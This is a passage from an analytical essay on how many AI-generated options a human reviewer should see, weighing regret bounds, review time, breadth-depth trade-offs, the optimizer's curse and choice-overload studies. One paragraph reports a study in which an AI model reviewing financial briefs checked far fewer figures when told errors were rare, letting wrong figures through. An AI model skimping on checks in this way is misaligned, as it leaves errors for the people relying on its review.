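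An earlier paper, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), studies decisions that affect several groups of people. The unknown is a single number that sets how much the worst-off group counts relative to the average. The paper proves that the number of policies needed for a regret ratio of at most ε is of order ln κ / ln(1/(1 − ε)), where κ is the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. For small ε this is about (ln κ)/ε, so with k policies the guaranteed regret shrinks as 1/k. In a simulation of sharing out aid after a disaster, the measured regret ratio was 29% with one policy, 10% with two, 6% with three and 0.2% with four.

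### Plans prepared before conditions are known

The rescue team prepares k plans now and uses the best one once it knows the conditions, an approach called *k-adaptability*. *Approximation Guarantees for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (Kurtz, 2021) considers plans that consist of n yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a route uses each of n roads. The cost of each decision is uncertain. The planner chooses the k plans to minimize the worst-case cost, which is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in the set when the decision costs turn out as badly as possible for that set.

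This is a worst-case cost in absolute terms and not a regret. The effect of a small k appears as the extra worst-case cost compared with having unlimited plans. If the possible costs form a convex set (any blend of two possible cost lists is also possible), n plans are as good as unlimited plans. For smaller k, Kurtz proves that

extra worst-case cost ≤ M × (n − k)/(k + 1)

where M is an upper limit on how much more one plan can cost than another.

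The proof uses the fact that the worst-case cost of a set equals the worst-case cost of the best mixture of its plans. Starting from the best mixture of n plans, we keep the k plans with the largest shares and give the leftover share to one of them. The i-th largest share can't be more than 1/i, so the leftover is at most 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n, which is at most (n − k)/(k + 1). Moving that share from one plan to another raises the cost by at most M per unit.

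With n = 100, the limit is 8.2M at k = 10, 0.98M at k = 50 and 0.11M at k = 90. Since the extra cost can never exceed M, the formula is useful only once k reaches about half of n. A slightly different count gives a tighter limit of M(1 − k/n), because the k largest of n shares always make up at least k/n of the total. This limit falls linearly, so the first few plans lower it no more than later ones do.

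Kurtz's facility-location example shows how loose the guarantee can be. A company must assign 1,000 customers to depots at up to 100 locations, so n = 100,000. By the formula, guaranteeing at most twice the ideal cost takes two thirds of n, or about 67,000 plans. But each assignment costs between 784 and 1,020, so once the depots are open, no complete plan can cost more than about 1.3 times another, and a single plan is enough to meet the guarantee.

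Measured costs fall much faster. Kurtz tested random road networks in which the cost of any road could rise by up to half, with the total increase limited to the equivalent of three or six fully affected roads. The extra worst-case cost, averaged over 100 networks, was:

| Plans prepared (k) | 20 junctions, three roads | 50 junctions, three roads | 50 junctions, six roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 11.9% | 22.7% |
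| 4 | 0.6% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A larger network with more possible disruptions needs more plans for the same protection. On the largest networks with six affected roads, six plans were about as good as two plans on the smallest networks with three affected roads.

The best set becomes easier to compute as k grows. For any fixed small k, the problem is NP-hard. Once k reaches n, it can be solved efficiently whenever the ordinary problem with known costs can, because the task reduces to finding the best mixture. Kurtz extends this result to values of k that fall short of n by a fixed number. If costs are bounded, a near-exact solution can still be computed efficiently for several standard problems, including the travelling salesman problem on complete networks, given a solver for the version with known costs.

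A human reviewer needs small sets, which are hard to solve exactly. On the 50-junction networks with six affected roads, Kurtz's exact method solved none of the 100 cases within two hours at k = 2 or k = 4, and 21 of them at k = 20. The percentages in the table come from a shortcut that solves the easy problem with n plans, then keeps the k plans with the largest shares.

All these gains depend on someone learning the conditions before making the choice. If the delivery manager must commit to a plan the evening before and has no better traffic forecast than the generator had, plans for other traffic conditions don't help. They do help if the manager can wait until the morning or has information that the generator lacked.

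### Approximate Pareto sets

A generator can also choose a set without assuming how the reviewer combines the attributes. Optimization researchers call the skyline the *Pareto front*, and Kim and colleagues note in their work on social welfare that finding it usually takes a great deal of computation. An *approximate Pareto set* with tolerance ε is smaller. For every plan in the pool, it contains one whose scores, multiplied by 1 + ε, would match or beat that plan's scores on every attribute.

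A version of the box construction from database research limits its size. Suppose the highest score on each attribute is R times the lowest. If the ends of each interval differ by a factor of 1 + ε, instead of all intervals having equal length, the construction gives

k ≤ ⌈ln R / ln(1 + ε)⌉^(d−1)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With three attributes, R = 10 and a tolerance of 10%, each of two attributes has 25 intervals, so at most 625 plans are enough. At two hours each, reviewing them would take the manager 1,250 hours. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number. In return, the set keeps the regret ratio below 10% for every linear utility, and also for multiplicative utilities whose exponents add up to 1. A generator that can rule out some tastes can manage with far fewer plans.

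### Where the first few options bring most of the gain

The next table compares the measured and calculated curves by the share of the single option's regret that a larger set removes.

| Problem | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator, settings placed freely | 75% | 89% | 96% |
| Data centre | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Drone, 98 states | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| Drone, 1,813 states | 87% | 87% | 88% |
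| Language models, safety | 88% | 96% | – |
| Aid after a disaster | 67% | 79% | 100% |
| Taxi with four routes | −15% | 91% | – |
| Random draws from a pool of 200 | 21% | 31% | 43% |

In most rows, two options remove at least two thirds of the regret. One would expect this if the unknown situations fall into two broad groups that call for different plans. The large drone, for example, has a low route and a high route, and once the set contains a good policy for each, a third policy removes little more regret.

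The taxi in the social-welfare experiments has to divide its time between four routes, and two policies did slightly worse than one. A larger set can do worse if it doesn't contain the smaller one, and these policies were learned imperfectly. Adding a third policy cut the regret ratio from 39% to 3%. Regret also fell slowly for the large road networks and for language models with four rewards, which still had a regret ratio of 6.8% at k = 5. Random draws again reduced regret the most slowly.

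Regret can level off and then fall again as the set grows. For the large drone, regret fell only from 0.017 to 0.015 between two and five policies, but it was 0.003 with ten. The data centre's regret barely changed between three and five policies, then fell by more than two thirds by ten. With seven policies, regret was still 2.81 in one of the three data-centre runs but had fallen to 1.17 and 1.39 in the other two. The runs differed only in their random starting points and test samples, so how long regret stayed level probably depended partly on which policies the clustering happened to pick.

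## The time and effort each extra option costs

The regret curves leave out the reviewer's time. The delivery example has so far used a flat cost of $300 for each plan shown, but a reviewer does several tasks, and the times they take don't all grow with k at the same rate. *Reading* a plan means understanding what it proposes, *checking* it means finding out whether its figures and claims are right, and *comparing* means deciding which of two plans is better.

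### Reading, checking and comparing

Reading and checking grow in proportion to k, since each new plan needs its own share of both. Comparing can grow faster. Each of the k plans has k − 1 others to set it against, and each pair counts once, so a full comparison covers k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Altogether,

review time = F + (a + b)k + m × k(k − 1)/2

where F is any one-off cost, such as reading the brief, and a, b and m are the times needed to read one plan, check one plan and compare one pair. Suppose the delivery manager's two hours per plan consist of 30 minutes of reading and 90 of checking, each pair takes a further 10 minutes, and F is zero.

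| Plans shown (k) | Reading | Checking | Comparing all pairs | Total | Cost of the last plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 h | 1.5 h | 0 | 2 h | $300 |
| 3 | 1.5 h | 4.5 h | 0.5 h | 6.5 h | $350 |
| 5 | 2.5 h | 7.5 h | 1.7 h | 11.7 h | $400 |
| 10 | 5 h | 15 h | 7.5 h | 27.5 h | $525 |
| 25 | 12.5 h | 37.5 h | 50 h | 100 h | $900 |

Comparing every pair of plans adds little time when k is small, but at k = 25 it takes as long as everything else combined. Hardly anyone would work through all 300 pairs. A manager who keeps a running favourite and compares each new plan only with that one makes k − 1 comparisons, which takes 90 minutes for ten plans instead of seven and a half hours. Total time then grows almost linearly with k again. The shortcut needs consistent judgement, because if the manager prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on the order of reading.

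Checking is the largest item in the table at small k, and how much of it a plan deserves depends on the generator. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. The best time to spend on a draft is then

κ × ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one, q is the chance that the draft contains one, c is the loss from missing it and R is the time needed to repair it. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q†, the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time, is 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error is worth checking for about 12 minutes, and one with a 1% chance for less than a minute.

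That formula is for a draft that somebody will use. When the manager sees five plans, only errors in the chosen plan do harm, so the manager can read all five, choose a favourite and check only that one. Leaving comparisons aside, this takes 4 hours instead of 10, and each extra plan costs $75 instead of $300. But errors can make a plan look good. For example, a route that leaves out a toll seems cheap. The favourite is therefore more likely than the average plan to contain a mistake, and if it fails the check, the manager has to go back to the others.

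### Hick's law

Interface designers often describe the cost of choice with a much flatter curve. Hick's law, from a 1952 experiment by the psychologist William Hick, relates the time to respond to the logarithm of the number of alternatives:

time = a + b log₂(n + 1)

*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) describes how Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and assigned each finger a key that matched one lamp. A random lamp lit up every five seconds, and the task was to press its key. Hick first practised for more than 8,000 trials. The slope b was about 0.2 seconds, so going from two lamps to ten added only about 0.4 seconds to the reaction time.

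If reviewing worked this way, with two hours for one plan and time proportional to log₂(k + 1), the manager could review all 200 plans in about 15 hours instead of 400. Liu and colleagues point out that a logarithmic curve is a reason to show more options, although designers usually cite the law as a reason to show fewer. By the formula (with log₂ n in place of log₂(n + 1)), finding one item among 32 on a single page takes a + 5b. Splitting the items at random over four pages raises the average to 2.5a + 7.5b.

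Hick's law doesn't fit newly generated plans. Hick knew every lamp and its key in advance, and however many lamps there were, he had to process only one signal, the lit lamp, which gave him the answer. The manager has new text to read for each plan and no signal showing which plan is right. Liu and colleagues restrict the law to simple tasks with up to about 16 equally likely alternatives and doubt that it extends to tasks that need much decision-making.

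Familiarity makes the same difference in computer menus. Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, argued that selection time is logarithmic for items people use often and linear for items they rarely use. People move the pointer straight to a familiar item, and the time that takes grows with the logarithm of the distance (Fitts's law, not Hick's), but they read down the list to find an unfamiliar one. Next week's delivery plans will all be unfamiliar, so the reviewer will have to read down the list.

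A sorted list allows a logarithmic search. If the generator sorts 200 plans by cost, a manager with a fixed budget can find the cut-off by checking at most eight plans, halving the list each time. But this only rules out the plans that are too expensive, and the manager still has to read the rest.

### Several phrases for an email

Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, measured the time and effort that extra options take when each option is a phrase of at most four words. They had 156 people write four emails each, with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases on screen at a time. The phrases came from GPT-2, an early language model.

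| Suggestions shown | Mean time per email | Mean time to choose a suggestion | Accepted suggestions later edited | People who found the number "just right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 s | – | – | – |
| 1 | 188 s | 2.4 s | 26% | 34% |
| 3 | 209 s | 4.0 s | 20% | 62% |
| 6 | 247 s | 5.5 s | 18% | 44% |

For time per email, only six suggestions differed significantly from none and from one. For edits, the significant difference was between six and one. The extra time had some benefit, since people with more phrases to choose from more often found one they could leave unchanged.

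In a straight-line fit, choosing time rises by about 0.6 seconds for each suggestion beyond the first. Buschek and colleagues expected something close to a line, because suggestions keep changing and people can't learn where to look. But three averages are too few to determine the shape, and a curve in log₂(n + 1) fits them slightly better than the line does. One possible reason is that people stopped at the first acceptable phrase and didn't spend time reading the rest. In lists of six, they took the top suggestion 5.8% of the time and the bottom one 1.6%. A manager who stopped early would also save time, but would miss any better plan further down.

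People also seem to have spent time on options they turned down. They accepted about eight suggestions per email, and choosing each one took 3.1 seconds longer with six suggestions on screen than with one. That accounts for about 26 of the 59 extra seconds per email. They probably spent much of the rest looking at lists they then dismissed.

A time limit can hide the extra time that more options take. A later study, *Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023), compared one suggestion with three among 129 people and found almost equal writing times, 305 and 306 seconds. But the researchers had told everyone to write for about five minutes, so the times had little room to differ. In their comments, 75 participants preferred several suggestions and 23 preferred one, in some cases because it was faster or less distracting.

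### One, three or nine AI analyses

Four-word phrases need no checking, but *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested options closer to a plan. Its 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each investigated whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. Analysts can defend several ways of answering either question from the same data, with answers ranging from negative to positive.

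For one question, participants saw a single analysis by an AI agent, with its result, the choices behind it and the code. For the other, they saw several analyses in a grid, ordered by the size of the result. Half of the participants saw three analyses and half saw nine. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses, then rated their mental effort on scales from 1 to 9. The table shows the estimated differences, with intervals in brackets.

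| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | +138 s (103 to 173) | +26 s (−64 to 115) |
| Effort from the complexity of the task | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Effort from the way the material was presented | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Productive effort, of the kind that leads to learning | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |
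| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |

The last row measures how far people moved towards an extreme result. It is 0 for someone who ignores the result and 1 for someone who adopts it completely, so a fall of 0.28 is large. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose the lowest or highest of the nine results for the single analysis to test whether people anchor on it. A generator that showed the middle result would mislead people less, so adding alternatives would correct less.

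The time figures suggest that most of the increase came from going from one analysis to several. Because half the participants saw three analyses and half saw nine, the figures imply that going from one to three added about 125 seconds and going from three to nine added another 26. That is roughly a minute for each of the first two extra analyses and four seconds for each of the next six.

The next six delivery plans may not be as quick to review, for several reasons. Some of the 125 seconds probably went on getting used to the grid, which happens only once. The comparison of three with nine was between different people and was not part of the preregistered tests, and its interval runs from a minute saved to nearly two minutes added. The researchers also encouraged participants to move on after ten minutes, which may have cut the longest reviews short. Four seconds is too short to check an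 analysis. People shown nine results in order of size could see the pattern at a glance, which was enough because they only had to update a belief, whereas the delivery manager has to pick one plan and run it.

### Review times for professional work

The best measurement for full-sized work comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which professionals from 44 occupations graded AI and human work on realistic tasks without knowing which was which. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes.

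The 109 minutes overestimates the time needed to review one option, because the experts were ranking at least two pieces of work and also had to read the request and its reference files. If there were two pieces, each took at most about 55 minutes. At the delivery manager's rate of $150 an hour, 55 to 109 minutes would cost roughly $140 to $270, so $300 per plan is a little high but realistic.

These review times limit k even apart from regret. Reviewing four drafts at 109 minutes each takes longer than doing the task from scratch, as does reviewing eight at 55 minutes each. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long the task would take an expert who kept asking for new drafts until one was good enough. With GPT-5, whose drafts beat the human's 39% of the time, the expert would need 2.6 drafts on average and finish 1.39 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts won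 12.5% of the time, the expert would need eight drafts on average and take more than twice as long as working alone. The researchers consider these estimates too pessimistic, since later reviews of the same task should go faster.

Most published times for software don't measure how long a reviewer spends on a change. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports how long accepted code changes stayed open: a median of 18 minutes for those by OpenAI's Codex, 3.9 hours for those by people and 17.2 hours for those by GitHub Copilot. Presumably no one was reviewing the change for most of those 17.2 hours. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites about 60 minutes of active work per change at Google, but that is the time developers spend getting a change through review, and it isn't specific to AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers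 278,790 review conversations and finds that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. If each round takes equally long, an AI-written option takes about 12% longer to review.

The time needed to review research proposals can determine how long each one should be. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) describes a test in which experts scored 32 proposals, 24 of them written by AI. The organisers kept each proposal to about a page, much shorter than a normal grant proposal, mainly to keep the workload manageable. This allowed them to include many proposals in the test.

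A short review time can mean that the reviewer left work for someone else. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with. The 18 minutes for Codex may reflect easy changes or reviewers who behaved like the second analyst.

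### When the reviewer's queue is full

So far we have valued an hour of the manager's time at the manager's wage. That is right if the firm can buy more hours at that wage, or if the manager would otherwise be idle. When the queue is full, an hour spent on one decision is taken from another, so we should value it at its *opportunity cost*, which is what it would have earned there.

Suppose the manager has two decisions to make this week and eight hours for reviewing, enough for four plans. The manager has already spent six hours reviewing two delivery plans and one plan for the other decision. The plans for each decision are shown at random from a pool with a standard deviation of $5,000. By the best-of-k table, a third delivery plan is worth about $1,400 and a second plan for the other decision about $2,800. Either is worth more than the $300 in wages needed to review it, but there is time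 for only one, so choosing the delivery plan gives up $2,800 to gain $1,400.

The last two hours should therefore go to the decision for which the manager has seen only one plan. The section "Whether k should rise with the stakes" covers how to divide a reviewer's time among many decisions.

Software teams are already short of review time. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that AI agents write. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes practitioners' worry that contributions now take much less effort to generate than to review, and it cites studies of code repositories in which many agent-written changes got no human review. If such a team asks for three versions of one change, the time spent reading the extra two may leave two other changes unread.

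### What a better display can cut

A good display saves the most effort when the reviewer is comparing options. If every plan follows the same template, with cost, speed and emissions always in the same place, the manager can read across a row instead of searching through documents. The layout can become familiar even though the plans are new. Several participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for such help, including filters, switches for individual choices and highlighted differences between analyses. Some wanted a simpler overview first, with details on request (see "Showing options in stages instead of fixing k").

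Highlighting the differences between plans can also reduce reading and checking. If a second plan shares 45 of its 50 routes with the first, the manager only has to study the other five. But plans that overlap this much are usually worth about the same, so highlighting saves the most time on options that add little. The manager still has to read all of a plan built on a different idea, such as sending electric vans out at night.

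Checking takes less effort when the evidence is easy to reach, for example when each fuel estimate links to the data behind it. In Lijo's model, this lowers κ, the time needed to find an error, so fewer errors get through. A more accurate generator mainly saves time, because the reviewer responds by checking less. This holds until the generator is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the effort.

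Some displays save time only by discouraging checks. Lijo had an AI model review financial briefs in which 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. The study did not test human reviewers, but a reassuring confidence score beside each delivery plan could plausibly have the same effect on a busy manager.

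Whatever the layout, the manager still has to judge, for every plan that is a serious contender, how much extra cost a cut in emissions justifies and whether the drivers will accept a night shift.

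## How the number of options affects the quality of the choice

So far the manager has spent two hours on each plan, so reviewing more plans has taken more time. If the manager has only four hours for the whole decision, each plan gets less time as k rises, and the manager will judge each one less accurately. Total review time stays the same, but selection loss goes up.

### Dividing a fixed number of hours

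We can use a simple model to calculate how much the number of options affects the quality of the choice. The true values of the plans follow a bell curve, and we measure them in standard deviations above the pool's average. The generator shows the manager k plans chosen at random. The manager spends the same amount of time on each plan, estimates its value as the true value plus a random error, and picks the plan with the highest estimate. Doubling the time spent on a plan halves the *variance* of the error (the square of its standard deviation), just as averaging twice as many independent pieces of evidence would.

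Suppose two hours on a plan leave an error variance of 1, so that the manager's errors are typically as large as the real differences between plans. With four hours in total, the error variance is 1 for two plans, 2 for four plans and 0.5k for k plans. The expected true value of the chosen plan then follows in three steps:

1. The estimates vary because the plans differ and because the manager makes errors, so their variance is 1 + 0.5k. The highest of the k estimates is on average mₖ × √(1 + 0.5k), where mₖ is the expected best of k draws from the best-of-k table.
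2. Real differences account for only one part in 1 + 0.5k of that variance. On average, a plan's true value is therefore its estimate divided by 1 + 0.5k.
3. Dividing the highest estimate by 1 + 0.5k gives an expected true value of mₖ / √(1 + 0.5k).

With eight plans, for example, the winner's estimate averages 1.42 × √5, or 3.18, and its true value averages a fifth of that, 0.64.

*Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2021) derives the same formula for anyone who splits a fixed amount of time among noisy options. The paper combines the time available and the ease of telling the options apart into one number, the *capacity* C, and the error variance is k/C. The manager with four hours has C = 2 and an error variance of 0.5k, while a manager with 20 hours has C = 10 and an error variance of 0.1k.

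| Plans shown (k) | Time per plan, of four hours | Best plan shown | Plan chosen, four hours | Selection loss, four hours | Plan chosen, 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 h | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1 h | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 34 min | 1.35 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 30 min | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 20 min | 1.63 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
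| 16 | 15 min | 1.77 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

With four hours, the manager does best at k = 7, but any k from 5 to 11 gives at least 97% of the maximum. Going from 8 plans to 16 lowers coverage regret by 0.34 and raises selection loss by 0.39, so the two changes nearly cancel. If the standard deviation is $5,000, showing 16 plans instead of 7 costs the firm about $240, and showing only 2 costs it about $1,200.

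With 20 hours, the peak moves to 13 or 14 plans, and any k from 9 to 20 comes within about 2% of it. More time raises the best k and makes each choice better.

The flat top depends on the generous assumption that every minute spent on a plan improves the estimate. In the last section, the manager spent 30 minutes reading a plan and 90 minutes checking it. Suppose the reading only tells the manager what the plan proposes, and all the evidence about its value comes from the checking. With four hours in total, the best k then falls from 7 to 4, and the curve drops steeply beyond it. The chosen plan is worth 0.51 at k = 4, 0.40 at k = 6 and 0.29 at k = 7. At k = 8 the manager spends all four hours reading, and the choice is no better than a random pick. With 20 hours, the best k falls only from 13 to 10. A firm that can't avoid combining long documents with short deadlines should therefore show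 very few plans.

### Breadth and depth

Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote treat this as a *breadth-depth dilemma*, in which someone with limited time can look briefly at many options or closely at a few. They find that when capacity is very small, the best number of options to look at is five, whatever the distribution of the options' values.

This follows from the formula. If C is tiny, the error variance k/C is much larger than 1, and the expected value of the chosen option is close to mₖ × √(C/k). Changing C scales this value by the same factor for every k, so the best k is the one with the largest mₖ/√k. This ratio is 0.40 for two options, 0.51 for four, 0.52 for five and 0.49 for ten. Four or six options are about 1% worse than five. The distribution of values doesn't matter because the errors, which follow a bell curve, account for nearly all the variation in the estimates.

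Above that level, the best number grows more slowly than capacity. If the options' values follow a bell curve, the best number is 7 at C = 2, 13 at C = 10 and about 50 at C = 100. If every value up to some maximum is equally likely, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote find that the best number grows roughly as the cube root of capacity, so the reviewer would need eight times as many hours to justify showing twice as many options. In both cases, most extra time should go towards examining each option more closely.

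These numbers are for options that look equally promising at the start. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote note that the best number is smaller for someone who already has information about the options' values, which a generator with useful scores provides. They also assume that the decision-maker divides up the time in advance. A manager who can drop a weak plan after ten minutes could start with more plans (see "Showing options in stages instead of fixing k").

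People who can choose how many options to examine do something similar. Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022), in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, had people buy apricots from imaginary suppliers. Participants got between 2 and 32 coins, and each coin bought one test apricot from a supplier of their choice. They learned which test apricots were good only after spending every coin. They then ordered 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had tested.

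Participants tested almost as many suppliers as they had coins when they had two or three, but only about 0.4 suppliers per coin with the largest budgets. Overall, the number of suppliers tested grew as roughly the 3/4 power of the number of coins, so doubling the coins led people to test about 1.7 times as many suppliers. They tested fewer when good suppliers were common, as they should in theory, but adjusted less than they should have. They also spread their coins more evenly among the chosen suppliers than was ideal, but Vidal and colleagues found that this reduced their performance only slightly.

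The apricot task suggests that the model's decline past the peak is partly avoidable. A manager who receives 16 plans and has four hours could judge only seven, picked at random, and expect 0.64 instead of the 0.59 that comes from trying to judge all 16. In practice, though, the manager might feel obliged to look at every plan, or might choose the seven by a poor rule, such as keeping the plans that look most familiar.

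### The optimizer's curse

The manager will sometimes pick the wrong plan, and will also expect too much of the one chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the manager overestimated it, and usually both contribute.

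*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that when a manager chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate is, on average, at least as high as the plan's true value. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is at most as high. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best plan's error. The best plan's error averages zero, so the chosen plan's error averages zero or more.

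In the model, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by mₖ × s²/√(1 + s²), where s² is the error variance. The next table shows this excess for the manager who has four hours in total and for one who spends two hours on each plan, however many there are.

| Plans shown (k) | Winner's estimate, four hours in total | Winner's true value | Excess | Excess with two hours for every plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
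| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 2.55 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 5.30 | 0.59 | 4.71 | 1.25 |

The excess grows with k even when the manager reviews every plan equally well, because more plans mean more chances of a large error. It grows much faster when the manager also has to rush. At a standard deviation of $5,000, a manager who picks from 16 plans in four hours expects the winner to be worth $26,500 more than an average plan, but it is worth only $2,900 more. With two plans, the manager expects $4,000 more and gets $2,000 more. A larger set can therefore raise a reviewer's expectations much more than it improves the choice.

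Smith and Winkler start with a simpler case, in which all the options are equally good and only the estimates differ. The expected disappointment is then 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and 1.54 for ten. These numbers match the best-of-k table because the chosen option is the one with the highest of k random errors.

The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. In another of their examples, three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. With Δ = 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. With Δ = 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. A simulation error made the overestimates too small in the original paper, which gave 0.22 for Δ = 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the error.

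Errors that affect every plan equally don't affect the comparison. If the manager's fuel price is too low for all the plans, they all look cheaper than they are, but their order doesn't change. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share components in this way, which reduces the expected disappointment.

Their remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. In the model, this means dividing each estimate by 1 + 0.5k, which moves it towards the pool's average. With eight plans, an estimate of 3.18 becomes 0.64, which is correct on average. If all the plans have had equal scrutiny, dividing every estimate by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot reduce selection loss.

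Correcting the estimates matters when the manager can reject all the plans. Suppose the firm's current plan is worth $5,000 more than the average plan in the pool, and the manager knows this. With eight new plans and four hours, the highest estimate exceeds $5,000 about 96% of the time. A manager who doesn't correct the estimates will therefore almost always switch, to a plan worth about $1,700 less on average than the current one. After correcting them, the manager would switch only about 10% of the time.

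The correction can also change the ranking of the plans if the manager spent more time on some than on others. Suppose the manager skims one plan for 15 minutes and estimates its value at 3, then reviews another for two hours and estimates its value at 1. The error variances are 8 and 1, so the corrected estimates are 3/9 and 1/2, and the second plan is the better choice.

The same curse inflates the generator's top scores before the manager sees any plans. If 200 plans were all equally good and the generator's errors had a standard deviation of $5,000, the top plan's score would exceed its true value by about $13,700 on average. A firm that shows these scores beside the plans should correct them first.

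### Choice overload

In the model, the manager always picks something. Psychologists have mostly studied whether large sets make people give up or leave them less happy with their choice, effects they call *choice overload*.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2000 as *When Choice is Demotivating*, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery store with either 24 jams or six. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one, according to IESE Insight's *How many choices should you offer your clients?* The experiment measured how many people bought jam, not whether those who chose from 24 jams picked a worse one. A shopper who leaves without jam also loses very little.

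Later experiments gave mixed results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger set was close to zero, but individual results varied widely, with larger sets hurting in some experiments and helping in others.

In *Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that overload is more likely when the task is difficult (for example, because time is short), the options are hard to compare, people are unsure what they want, or they hope to decide with little effort. Once they accounted for these conditions, larger sets had a reliable effect.

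The two analyses are compatible, since real effects in opposite directions can average to zero. They differ on how well the effect can be predicted in a new case. Researchers can usually find conditions that fit existing results, but those conditions may fit the next experiment less well. Still, two of the conditions clearly apply to the delivery manager, who is short of time and has no plan that is best on all three of cost, speed and emissions. The manager's preferences may also be uncertain, since the manager has never had to put a price on emissions. But the manager knows the business, and choosing a plan is part of the job.

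In RetailWire's *Will 'less is more' or 'more is better' online merchandising*, Stanford marketing professor Itamar Simonson says that people who first decide whether to buy are more likely to buy if there are many options, while people who first decide which product to buy can find a large set harder to choose from. A manager who needs a plan by Monday is in the second group, while someone considering whether to replace a schedule that already works may be in the first.

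#### A field experiment with 1.6 million shoppers

*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller sets on far more people. The researchers worked with the Chinese retailer Alibaba for two months in 2020. When a customer asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes, the customer received an automatic message. The researchers varied whether this message showed only that product or added one, two or three similar ones chosen by an algorithm. More than 1.6 million customers viewed a message.

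UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports that the chance of a purchase was highest with two products and lower with three or four. The drop was larger for expensive products and on working days, and larger for beauty products, electronics, and food and drink than for clothing.

The experiment doesn't show that the manager should see only two plans. Long and colleagues attribute as much as 64% of the drop to customers who never clicked on any of the products. A reviewer whose job is to choose a plan is less likely to leave them all unopened, although a busy one may put off the task. The customers had also already shown interest in the first product, so the extra ones competed with something they had picked for themselves. And the experiment measured whether people bought, so we can't tell from it whether those who saw four products chose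 better or worse than those who saw two.

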